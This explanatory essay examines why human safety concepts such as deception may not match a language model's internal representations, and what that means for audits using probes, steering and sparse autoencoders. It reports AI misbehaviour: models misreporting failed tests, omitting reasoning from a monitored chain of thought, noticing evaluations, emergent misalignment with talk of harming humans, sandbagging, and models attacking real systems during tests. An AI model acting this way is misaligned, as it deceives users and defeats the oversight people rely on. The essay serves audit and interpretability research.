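# Mismatch between human safety concepts and a model's internal concepts in AI audits

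## What auditors look for inside a model, and three ways the search can miss

An AI audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has undesired goals, dispositions or behaviours. Auditors look for safety concepts with ordinary-language names, such as deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). People coined most of these terms to describe one another. A large language model learns from text that contains them, but training does not require it to organise its computation around them. The model develops its own set of distinctions, called its internal ontology, which may include none that corresponds to "deception". A concept mismatch occurs when no single internal state of the model corresponds to a safety concept. The problem is most serious for audits that examine a model's internal states as well as its behaviour.

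### Why auditors look inside

Auditing is one part of what safety researchers call oversight. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body), lists two others, monitoring a model while it is in use and investigating incidents afterwards. All three draw on the same few sources of evidence. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists a model's actions, its messages to other AI systems, its chain of thought (the "thinking" text it writes while working on a task), and its internal activations (the numbers it computes along the way).

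Suppose a company uses a model to write software. A user asks whether the latest version passed its tests, and the model answers that it did, although two tests failed. The false answer alone doesn't show that the model deceived the user. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard philosophical account, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone else to form a false belief. A model that misread the test log has made a mistake, and a model playing a part in a story the user asked for hasn't deceived anyone either. Auditors mostly worry about strategic deception, which is systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To tell that from error, they need to know what the model represented internally about the failed tests and what purpose its answer served.

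An auditor who wants to know whether a model deliberately misreported test results would naturally look first at its chain of thought. If the model had written there that two tests failed but it would report a pass because the user wants to ship today, the auditor would have an answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommended research and investment in monitoring this text for an intent to misbehave, and warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

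Later evidence supports the warning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports UK AISI's results from testing frontier models before release. The institute found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than it had expected. One of these properties is models' need to write down their reasoning. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified item out of their written reasoning when a tester tells them to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures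 on how often models do this without being told to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale. It reports that base models that predict text better also reason better without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give a model more control over what its chain of thought contains. The researchers acknowledge that these are imperfect proxies.

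So an innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence than it was in 2025, because a model could go from "two tests failed" to "report a pass" without writing that step down. Behavioural tests have a related problem, because a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. 凤凰网科技 describes a pre-release test in which, in 96% of runs, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

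That leaves auditors with the activations, and the tools for studying them vary widely in maturity, according to Jordan Taylor's summary of the May report. Simple tools have begun to enter production, while auditors use the more advanced ones experimentally and can't yet base broad safety-critical decisions on them. The tools also depend on models having internal representations that humans can interpret, which UK AISI counts among the properties of today's models that may not last. The 25 experts its researchers interviewed disagreed about the extent and impact of what Taylor calls "non-human concepts".

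### Starting from the concept, starting from the model

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as *a*⁽ˡ⁾ = *f*⁽ˡ⁾(*a*⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where the activations *a* at layer *l* are a function of the activations at the previous layer. The activations at each layer can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Early work on image models suggested that single neurons stood for things like *red* or *vertical edge*. Many researchers now suspect that in larger networks, information lies along directions in the space, each spread over many neurons. On this view, the further the point lies along a certain direction, the more strongly the model represents, for example, that the text is in French. A feature is a recurring internal pattern, often a direction, that researchers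 take to stand for something or to do a definite job.

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a pattern inside a model and for the thing in the world that the pattern represents, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues warn against confusing the two. Auditors can easily make this mistake. Someone who reports a "deception feature" may have established that a pattern exists but only guessed at what it represents.

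An auditor can start from a human concept, such as deception. They collect exchanges in which a model answered honestly and others in which it answered deceptively, record the activations at one layer, and train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property chosen in advance. The probe usually computes a score *w* · *a* + *b* from the activations *a*, and training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until deceptive cases score high and honest ones low. A similar method uses contrast pairs, which are prompts that differ only in the property of interest, such as an instruction to report the test results truthfully and one to misreport them. The auditor subtracts the average activation of one set from that of the other to get a direction, *v*. With either method, the auditor then runs the suspicious exchange and checks how "deceptive" it scores.

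A probe's high score doesn't prove that the model represents the concept being probed. Joshi and colleagues use the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. If a probe predicts refusal from the activations at some layer, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model doesn't necessarily represent it there. Earlier layers may encode some other concept that drives both the activations and the refusal. The same problem applies to the false test report. If the deceptive examples in the training set all came from role-play, the probe may detect role-play rather than deception.

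To learn more, the auditor has to intervene in the model's computation. Steering means changing the activations *a* along a feature, typically by replacing them with *a* + *αv*, where *v* is the feature's direction and *α* is the strength, and observing what the model then does. Suppose steering along the "deception" direction makes the model misreport test results, and steering the opposite way makes it disclose the failures. Then the direction has a causal influence on the reports, at least under the conditions the auditor tried. This doesn't establish that the direction is *the* mechanism of deception, or that it would have the same effect on unfamiliar prompts. Joshi and colleagues note the same limit for refusal. They also point to cases where a probe is accurate but steering along the same direction doesn't reliably change behaviour.

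All of this assumes that the auditor knew to ask about deception. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the model instead. It is a second, smaller network, which researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary:

*a* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

The *d*'s are the directions in the dictionary and the *z*'s are their strengths, nearly all of which are zero for any given piece of text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once. The network learns these directions without labels, and each one is a candidate feature.

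The dictionary isn't unique. Changing the settings produces more or fewer features, at a finer or coarser grain, and Williams and colleagues note that experimenters lack a principled basis for choosing between the results. The features also have no names at first. Usually a language model looks at examples of text where a feature is active and writes a short description, called an automatic label. The auditor then searches the labels for words like "deception" or "lying", so the method tends to end up relying on human concepts even though it begins without them.

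### Three forms of mismatch

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reproduces a 2022 diagram by the interpretability researcher Been Kim that shows human concepts (H) and machine concepts (M) as two partly overlapping sets. Hewitt and colleagues are wary even of the concepts in the overlap. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a language model. OpenAI researchers found in 2017 that its activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call what it tracks sentiment_M, as a reminder that this is a machine concept which partly coincides with the human one and probably differs from it in systematic ways. They add that researchers like to find human-seeming things in networks, and that a familiar label reinforces this bias.

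In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) included "Concept Mismatch between AI and Humans" as one of eleven headings under the claim that tools for interpreting models are missing or unfaithful. They thought that finding concepts by studying the model might work better than starting with concepts the researcher has picked, but that someone would still have to translate between the model's concepts and the researcher's.

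Mismatch between human and model concepts can take three forms in an audit. Kim's diagram is a good starting point, but it suggests that mismatch always means one side has a concept the other lacks.

One human word may cover several internal states. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits (working parts of a network) that an auditor might find. One detects regulatory oversight and conceals a capacity to write malware. Another suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone who reports sharp chest pain and instead sends them to emergency care. Standard tools might flag all three as the same "deceptive" mechanism, since each conceals information that the model contains, but removing the second and third would do harm. The opposite error is also possible, because a probe trained on one kind of concealment may fail to detect another. Perhaps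 the model that misreported the tests has one state for covering up its own failures and a separate one for telling users what they hope to hear, and the auditor's examples contained only the second.

A model may also have an internal state that no human word describes. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised people who follow top-level Go with its 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a general concept, some pattern on the board, that humans had not thought of and still don't understand. A stable, causally active feature for which humans have no adequate concept is an alien feature. Auditors can't train a probe for one directly, because a probe needs labelled examples and nobody would know how to label them. An SAE could find the feature, but the automatic label might describe it as the nearest familiar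 idea, such as "software errors", and an auditor searching for deception would overlook it.

Finally, there may be no single internal state that corresponds to the property. Deception is a relational property because it depends on another agent's beliefs as well as on the model. Suppose the model sends the same false test report to two users, one of whom has the log of the failing tests open. The model's activations can be identical in both cases, but only the other user ends up with a false belief. The auditor could look instead for an attempt to deceive, which doesn't have to succeed. But even an attempt seems to involve representations of the test results and of what the user will think, and an aim that connects them. These might sit in different layers or arise at different moments of a long task, so there might be no single place where a probe could detect deception.

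The remedies also differ. An auditor who suspects that "deception" covers several different internal states can replace it with narrower terms and train a probe for each. This won't help if no word fits the state. If the state is spread across the model rather than held in one place, making the probe more accurate won't locate it.

Researchers and philosophers disagree about how common each form of mismatch is in real models and how much it harms an audit. They hold roughly five views. The first is that models learn largely human concepts, so most safety words will have a counterpart that auditors can find inside the model. The second is that models also use real concepts of their own, for which humans have no words. The third is that safety properties are spread across many parts of a model, or across the model and its surroundings, rather than belonging to a single internal state. The fourth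 is that deception and goals are patterns in behaviour, which an observer identifies by treating the model as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The fifth, eliminativism, is that words like "belief" and "goal" refer to nothing real in these systems, and that auditors should replace these words.

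## The view that models learn largely human concepts

An auditor who trains a probe for deception assumes that the model represents deception internally. On the most optimistic of the five views, this assumption is probably correct. Some of its defenders argue that the physical world pushes any capable learner towards roughly the concepts humans have. Others argue that training a model to predict human writing rewards it for tracking the categories people use when they write. The two arguments are independent, and the second is stronger for language models.

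### Information that survives at a distance

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the argument from the physical world in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A full description of a gas in a box would give the position and velocity of every molecule, but each collision magnifies any small error in that description, so the details soon become useless for prediction. The energy, number of molecules and volume stay fixed, and the gas laws use only a few numbers like these. Similarly, a gear consists of a huge number of jostling atoms, but you only need its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

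Wentworth calls a short summary of this kind an abstraction. If *X* is the detailed state of a system, *f*(*X*) is the summary and *Y* is something far away, then

*P*(*Y* | *X*) ≈ *P*(*Y* | *f*(*X*))

Someone who knows the summary learns almost nothing more about *Y* from the remaining detail. In a later AXRP interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described a supporting result called the telephone theorem. It applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours. Information has to pass through many intermediaries to reach a distant place, and noise along the way destroys everything except what the intermediaries transmit almost perfectly.

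The natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims. The first, abstractability, is that most physical systems have a short summary containing whatever matters far from the system. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn and use approximately the same summaries. If all three hold, Wentworth expects that researchers with the right mathematics could find familiar concepts inside a neural network.

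The telephone theorem supports only abstractability. An auditor also needs human-compatibility and convergence, and the case for those is weaker. Wentworth wrote in 2021 that researchers lacked even the tools to test the hypothesis, and later said in the interview that the mathematics didn't yet address which agents would converge. The plan was to simulate realistic systems, compute what information persists at a distance, and check whether people would recognise it. Researchers would then train learners in simulated worlds with known abstractions and look for those abstractions inside the learners.

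Wentworth's best informal evidence is that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A learner choosing blindly among all possible rules for sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples would need something like 2^1,000,000 examples, because such images can take so many forms. Babies must therefore start with a much shorter list of things worth naming. Natural abstractions would explain this list, but so would a brain that evolution has already tuned to human concerns, which AI systems don't have.

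### What human text rewards

A language model learns from what people wrote, and people write constantly about what other people want, believe and hide. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a base model has learned only to predict text). The model completed a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been quietly pursuing it himself. David gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this well, a model has to track what David wants, what Linda believes, and how her belief differs from the truth. These make up most of what deception involves, and a model that tracks them will predict novels, court reports and office emails better than one that doesn't.

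Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, turn this intuition into a theorem. They assume that human-interpretable concepts *c*, such as a topic or a sentiment, generate both a stretch of text *x* and the word *y* that comes next:

*p*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *p*(*x* | *c*) *p*(*y* | *c*) *p*(*c*), summed over all combinations of concepts.

An ideally trained model predicts the next word with the true probabilities. Liu and colleagues write those probabilities down twice, once in terms of the model's representation of the text, *f*(*x*), and once in terms of the concepts. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the representation gives

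*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* log *p*(*c* | *x*) + *b*

where *A* is a fixed matrix, *b* is a constant, and log *p*(*c* | *x*) lists the log-probability of each combination of concepts given the text. In other words, the model's activations are a linear mixture of how likely each combination is. This would explain why simple probes and steering directions work as often as they do. Experiments on simulated data and on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families gave results consistent with the theorem.

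The theorem gives an auditor limited reassurance, because its algebra doesn't require the concepts to be human. The *c*'s could be any discrete hidden causes of text, and Liu and colleagues assume that they are ones people would recognise. The theorem also requires the text to leave little doubt about which concepts produced it. That is reasonable for "this is in French" or "this is about sport", but less so for deception, since a competent liar writes what an honest person would write. Liu and colleagues give a speaker's intent as an example of something that may not show in the wording. Deception is easier to identify in fiction, where narrators often tell the reader who is lying, than in forum posts, which usually lack such statements.

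### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, give reasons to expect that a model uses the same representation when it recognises a liar in a novel as when it misreports its own test results. Under their persona selection model, a language model learns to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, during pre-training (the long first phase, in which it predicts text). These include real people, fictional people and fictional AIs. Post-training, which turns the result into a product, selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users mostly talk to this character, and its traits largely determine how the system behaves. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the underlying network, but they think it is as sensible to attribute them to the Assistant as to the characters David and Linda.

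Some of the evidence cited for this view comes from experiments on emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. This makes sense if training shifts the model's estimate of what sort of character the Assistant is, because someone who slips vulnerabilities into other people's software is more likely than average to be malicious. The broader misbehaviour doesn't appear when the training prompts explicitly ask for the same insecure code, since writing it on request isn't a sign of malice.

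Evidence for this view also comes from inside models. In a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned in this way, Wang and colleagues (2025) could increase or suppress the bad behaviour by steering a feature that was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pre-training text. More generally, sparse autoencoders trained on a model before post-training usually still work afterwards, which suggests that most of its features survive.

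Marks and colleagues draw three conclusions for audits. Dangerous behaviour should have recognisable causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. When the Assistant deceives someone, the model should represent the deception in much the same way as it represents deceptive humans in its training text, so auditors have plenty of examples to help them find the relevant activations. The Assistant's traits may also be active while the model is running, so a probe could detect them. If these conclusions are right, auditors can sensibly monitor a list of traits that researchers have drawn up in advance, as Anthropic does for deception before it releases a model.

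They also caution that representations a model carries over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than ones it learns from scratch in post-training. If so, researchers would find mostly the carried-over kind, whatever the true proportions, which weakens the evidence from features. In one study that looked for features specific to post-trained models, under 1% qualified. But such features often concern refusals and responses to false information, which are close to what auditors care about.

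The rival hypothesis is that an alien agent is playing the Assistant character. AI researchers often picture this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view the network has its own goals, plays the Assistant only because that serves them, and could stop in unfamiliar circumstances. An auditor who found that the Assistant was honest would have learned only about the character. At the opposite extreme is what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, in which the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters in it have goals.

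Observations by Marks and colleagues count somewhat against both the view that a model is a hidden agent with stable goals and the view that it is a neutral simulator. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text as a base model would. Claude Opus 4.6, given an unformatted request for a poem about cats, treated it as a line in a data file and wrote more of the file. A hidden agent with stable goals would presumably show itself more often. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 isn't a neutral simulator. Experimenters gave it a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide its next task, with heads for a probability puzzle and tails for planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message and report how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, whereas its base model, across many versions of this test, put the chance of the preferred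 outcome at about half. Defenders of each view can accommodate both findings, and Marks and colleagues don't think such observations settle much.

They also describe a less dramatic possibility that should worry auditors more. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. Both mislead the user, but in the second case no character is lying, so a probe trained on lying characters might well fail to flag it. A crude mechanism for choosing characters is enough to produce this, even without an alien mind.

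Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. It rests partly on the idea that post-training teaches a model little that is fundamentally new, and they expect that to become less true as developers scale up post-training. They hadn't noticed the account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they hadn't measured its usefulness.

### Do separately trained models agree?

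If the world, or the written record of it, favours particular concepts, then models trained by different teams should organise things in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from images and another from text. In support, they reported that similarity scores between vision models and language models rose with capability.

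Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the rise in some of these scores was an artefact. They took 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. The vision model turns each image into a point in its activation space, the language model does the same with each caption, and the researchers measure how well the two arrangements of points match. Global measures compare the arrangements as wholes. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares the similarities between all pairs of points in one model with those in the other. A local measure, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, uses only the ten closest points to each item. If *N*₁(*i*) and *N*₂(*i*) are the neighbours of item *i* in the two models, the score is the average over all items of

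|*N*₁(*i*) ∩ *N*₂(*i*)| / 10

Two things inflate the global scores. A wider model gives each point more coordinates, and with a limited number of samples this produces similarity by chance, even between unrelated data. Deeper models have an advantage too, because researchers usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, and more layers mean more chances of a lucky match. Neighbour overlap suffers much less from width: its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 1%, however wide the models are. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that images and captions no longer corresponded, and recomputed the best-layer score each time. They then set a threshold *τ* that chance alone would exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score *s* for measures with a maximum of 1:

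calibrated score = max((*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0)

The correction reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. These correlations show how closely similarity tracks capability, not how similar the models are. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

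*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) challenges the negative half of this result, arguing that it confuses whether a measure is local or global with whether it uses distances. The researchers linked all the points in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them all, and counted the links that two models share. This global measure also rose with capability after calibration, and the trend flattened only when they required the lengths of the links to match as well. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join a point to its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one.

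Shi and colleagues also object to the calibration itself. Because it works on the best score over all layers, it can remove a real trend along with a spurious one. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 between CKA and model size into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question. Even the local agreement depends on the scale at which it is measured. Koepke and colleagues had found that neighbour overlap drops sharply on larger sets of samples, and concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop to the test becoming stricter, since the ten nearest neighbours lie closer together in a larger set.

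The local result suggests that capable models increasingly represent the same pictures and captions as similar. This is encouraging for an auditor because, if it carried over to conversations, two models might both place a false test report near other false reports. But that would not be enough for a probe, which draws one boundary across the whole space. Two models can place the same conversations near each other while only one of them has a single direction that separates deceptive conversations from honest ones.

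### From "tree" to "deception"

Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Two models could converge on a concept that people lack. They could also converge because developers build them in similar ways and train them on overlapping collections of human photographs and text. That second explanation supports the argument from human writing, since it means that models absorb whatever structure people put into their records. But it offers little support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is supposed to hold for learners with very different histories.

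"Deception" may be a harder case than "tree". Information about a tree is mostly found in one place and is useful for many purposes. Deception is relational, so the information about it is split between a speaker and a listener. Wentworth is nevertheless optimistic about agency, which the AXRP interview describes as a clean concept that nobody has yet found the right language for. If agents, goals and beliefs are all natural abstractions, deception might be somewhat natural too, since people can define it in those terms.

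Wentworth accepts that some human words may match no natural abstraction. He suggests that we can recognize such a word because people who use it keep getting confused when they talk to each other, since no two of them have quite the same concept. By contrast, the dispute about whether a whale is a fish doesn't show that "fish" is a bad concept. Words pick out clusters of similar things, and a whale is at the edge of the fish cluster because of its body shape and inside the mammal cluster because of its genetics and metabolism.

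By this standard, "deception" does fairly well. Nearly everyone would agree that a model that hides failed tests to please its user is deceiving that user. People disagree about bluffing, tactful omission and playing a part, but those look like borderline cases, as whales were. But an AI system may produce borderline cases far more often than people do. The switch from Alice to Bob is one, and a model's internal boundary could fall on either side of it without anyone being wrong about the central cases.

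### Sensors, goals and scale

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against convergence, claiming that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost always because the systems are alike. If one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first will form a concept of blue. The essay uses a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares to show that goals matter too. A player who scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white will find it useful to think in halves, while a player who scores points for a black centre and a white rim will think in terms of centre and rim. The players form different concepts even though they see the same board and have the same memory limits. If defenders of the hypothesis respond by requiring similar sensors, surroundings, constraints and goals, they are claiming little more than that identical systems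 form identical concepts.

A defender replied in the comments that these differences matter mainly for weak or narrow systems. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. The defender argued that a system could in principle do without natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Reasoning correctly with little computation requires natural abstractions. The defender also accepted that the hypothesis would be false if generally capable systems with different goals failed to converge. Another commenter imagined both players on the same board, where each has to predict the other, so the one that thinks in halves also needs the concepts of centre and rim.

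That last reply applies well to language models. Most of what they do is predict and deal with people, so they need human concepts whether or not their own aims require them. The camera objection is also weaker for language models, because the text they learn from already records what human eyes picked out. The argument from goals is harder to dismiss. A model may need the concept of deception to predict people without using that concept to choose its own actions. If its developers reward it for passing tests, it might rely on something closer to "what the grader will check", which usually matches honesty but differs from it in the cases that matter.

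A further difficulty is that different observers may summarise the same system at different levels of detail. The gas has a short summary only for an observer who can't follow its molecules. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, pressed Wentworth on where that uncertainty comes from if physics is deterministic, and Wentworth answered that any observer is a small part of the world and can't store the exact state of the rest. His answer supports the claim that every observer must summarise, but one with finer instruments or more memory could keep distinctions that we discard.

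The reply about infrared also suggests that if growing capability brings natural concepts within reach, a system more capable than we are may have reached some that we haven't. Convergence would then guarantee that the model's concepts are natural, but not that we already have words for them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expects a powerful AI's concepts to be largely alien to us.

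## The view that models use real concepts humans have no words for

A capable model might arrive at concepts that are natural in Wentworth's sense but that people haven't reached. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss concepts that a machine understands but its human interpreter doesn't. People could learn many of these with effort and a good explanation. The worrying ones are those that nobody can effectively translate into human terms, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts.

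They conjecture that generally intelligent neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. Interpretability research depends on something like this being true, because otherwise even perfect tools couldn't explain a model to an auditor. Ayonrinde and Jaburi broaden the conjecture into a Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time, memory aids and concise explanations. In its weak form, they could understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw an analogy with computers, each of which can in principle simulate any other, but give no argument that either form is true. They add that if someone refuted even the weak form, researchers in the field should consider working on something else.

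The weak form may not be enough for an audit, because people could understand nearly everything a model does and still be unable to understand the concept behind its one dangerous decision.

The term "alien feature" is broader than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's alien concepts because it requires only that humans have no adequate concept now. It is fairly plausible that models have features people haven't named yet. The claim that people could never understand some of them is much stronger, and there is hardly any evidence for it.

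### Identifying a feature without interpreting it

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the most developed case for alien features. It defines *M* as all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and *H* as the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. It calls the distinctions in the remainder, *X* = *M* \ *H*, xeno-representations. *H* is narrower than the human circle in Been Kim's diagram because it leaves out human concepts that the model lacks.

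Proponents of this view mainly argue that researchers can identify a representation without being able to interpret it. Researchers might know where a pattern occurs, when it is active and what happens if they change it, and still not know what it represents. Similarly, biologists have mapped a good deal of structure in sperm whale calls, including rhythm and tempo, without knowing what most of the calls are for.

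Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a candidate. Researchers must be able to find the same structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts. Intervening on it must affect the model's computation or behaviour. And the available methods for describing its meaning must give weak or unstable answers while the structure itself stays stable. They write the intervention test as

*P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + *δ*)) ≠ *P*(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*))

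where *Z* is the internal variable, *Y* is some measurable consequence, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the variable instead of just observing it. The effect has to exceed that of a random change of the same size. It should also appear in fresh data, since a search through thousands of features will turn up some coincidences. *Y* can be something odd, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a".

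The requirement that descriptions be weak or unstable is the most doubtful of these. They might vary because the describing tool is poor, or because the feature mixes two ordinary concepts. Passing all the tests therefore shows only that nobody has interpreted the feature yet. Pierucci and colleagues accept that a feature with a well-established causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

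It is also hard to show that an uninterpreted feature represents anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations carry information about some property, the model uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Researchers can check that a model uses a feature without knowing what it stands for, but they need to know what it is supposed to represent to tell when it misrepresents something.

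Interpretability studies keep finding familiar features. Pierucci and colleagues say this is because researchers mostly search for familiar ones, since probes and feature labels both rely on human concepts. The criticism is fair, and it means the published record can't show that alien features are rare. But the record would look the same if models had learned mostly human concepts from human text.

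Pierucci and colleagues give hypothetical examples. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that sets up a resolution and then avoids it, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "Violated expectation" roughly covers these cases, but the model might be tracking something more exact. An auditor who saw only the promises could mistake it for a deception feature. Another example is the point halfway between a model's representation of love and its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Any two points have a midpoint, so this one matters only if the model uses it systematically.

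### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that models' internal states allow distinctions that people can't describe. Let *Z* now be the set of all possible internal states at one layer of a model. Any subset of *Z* counts as a property, because it separates the states in it from the rest. The set of all properties is therefore the power set of *Z*, written 𝒫(*Z*).

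Every description, whether in English, mathematics or code, is a finite string of symbols. You could list all the strings by length, and alphabetically within each length, then number them in order. So there are no more describable properties than whole numbers.

If *Z* is infinite, there are more properties than that. Suppose someone offers a complete numbered list, *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃ and so on. Choose a different state for each number, *z*₁, *z*₂, *z*₃ and so on. Now define a new property *Q* that includes *z*₁ only if *P*₁ leaves it out, includes *z*₂ only if *P*₂ leaves it out, and continues in the same way. *Q* differs from every property on the list in at least one state, so the list wasn't complete. This is Cantor's diagonal argument. If 𝒟 is the set of describable properties and ℕ is the set of whole numbers, then

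|𝒟| ≤ |ℕ| < |𝒫(*Z*)|

and some properties have no description.

Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so *Z* is finite and every property has some description, if only a complete list of the states that have it. But almost every property would need a description far too long for anyone to read. A layer of 1,000 numbers at 16 bits each has *N* = 2^16,000 possible states, a number with 4,817 digits. There are 2^*N* properties of those states, but fewer than 2^7,000,000 descriptions of up to a million characters in an alphabet of 100 characters.

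Nameless distinctions are therefore possible. By the same reasoning, most sets of whole numbers have no description, but nobody concludes that arithmetic is alien to us. Almost all of the indescribable properties are arbitrary collections of states that would be useless to any model. Pierucci and colleagues recognise this, and treat whether trained models use nameless distinctions as a question for experiment.

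The argument seems even weaker than they allow. A model's weights fit in a finite file, so any distinction the model computes has a finite description, such as "the states in which feature 4,217 is above 0.3". Any feature that researchers isolate can also be described by the procedure for isolating it. So real models don't compute the properties that Cantor's argument shows have no finite description, and auditors couldn't find them. An auditor needs to know whether anyone can understand a feature after locating it, and counting descriptions doesn't show that.

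### Safety categories that may be incomplete

Pierucci and colleagues also criticise safety evaluation on grounds that don't depend on the cardinality argument. Evaluators start from a human theory of a dangerous behaviour, such as sycophancy or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), and build a scenario to elicit it. The category may describe the resulting behaviour well without matching whatever inside the model selected it. A model's observation, its earlier internal state and its circumstances might produce a variable *ξ*, which then produces the action. Pierucci and colleagues suggest *ξ* could encode a relation among oversight, available tools, uncertainty and how complete the task is.

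Suppose a variable like that caused the false test report. It would produce what looks like deception in one setting and ordinary diligence in another. The model could pass tests for every category on the auditor's list without anyone having examined *ξ*. Pierucci and colleagues would keep the existing categories but also search the model's internals for stable features that predict its actions.

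Pierucci and colleagues illustrate the problem with Anthropic's investigation of incidents in 2026 in which Claude models attacked real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulated. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it had reached the real internet. But making it clearer to the model that the systems were real didn't reliably stop the attacks. Anthropic then warned against inferring the model's beliefs from its chain of thought alone. Pierucci and colleagues say the case isn't evidence of a xeno-representation. An ordinary concept that the model didn't write about could have caused the attacks.

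Their most plausible suggestion is that alien features might come from training that doesn't use human text. They cite experiments in which AI agents learned to communicate from scratch and solved their tasks almost perfectly, using signals that people found hard to interpret. In another experiment, agents that began with human language drifted away from it once their reward depended only on the task. If developers train teams of agents together, the agents' signals and internal states could adapt to each other with little pressure to stay close to human categories. This fits with Marks and colleagues' expectation that their persona account will become less accurate as post-training grows. But a signal that people can't read can still have an ordinary meaning, such as "two tests failed".

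### Chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero

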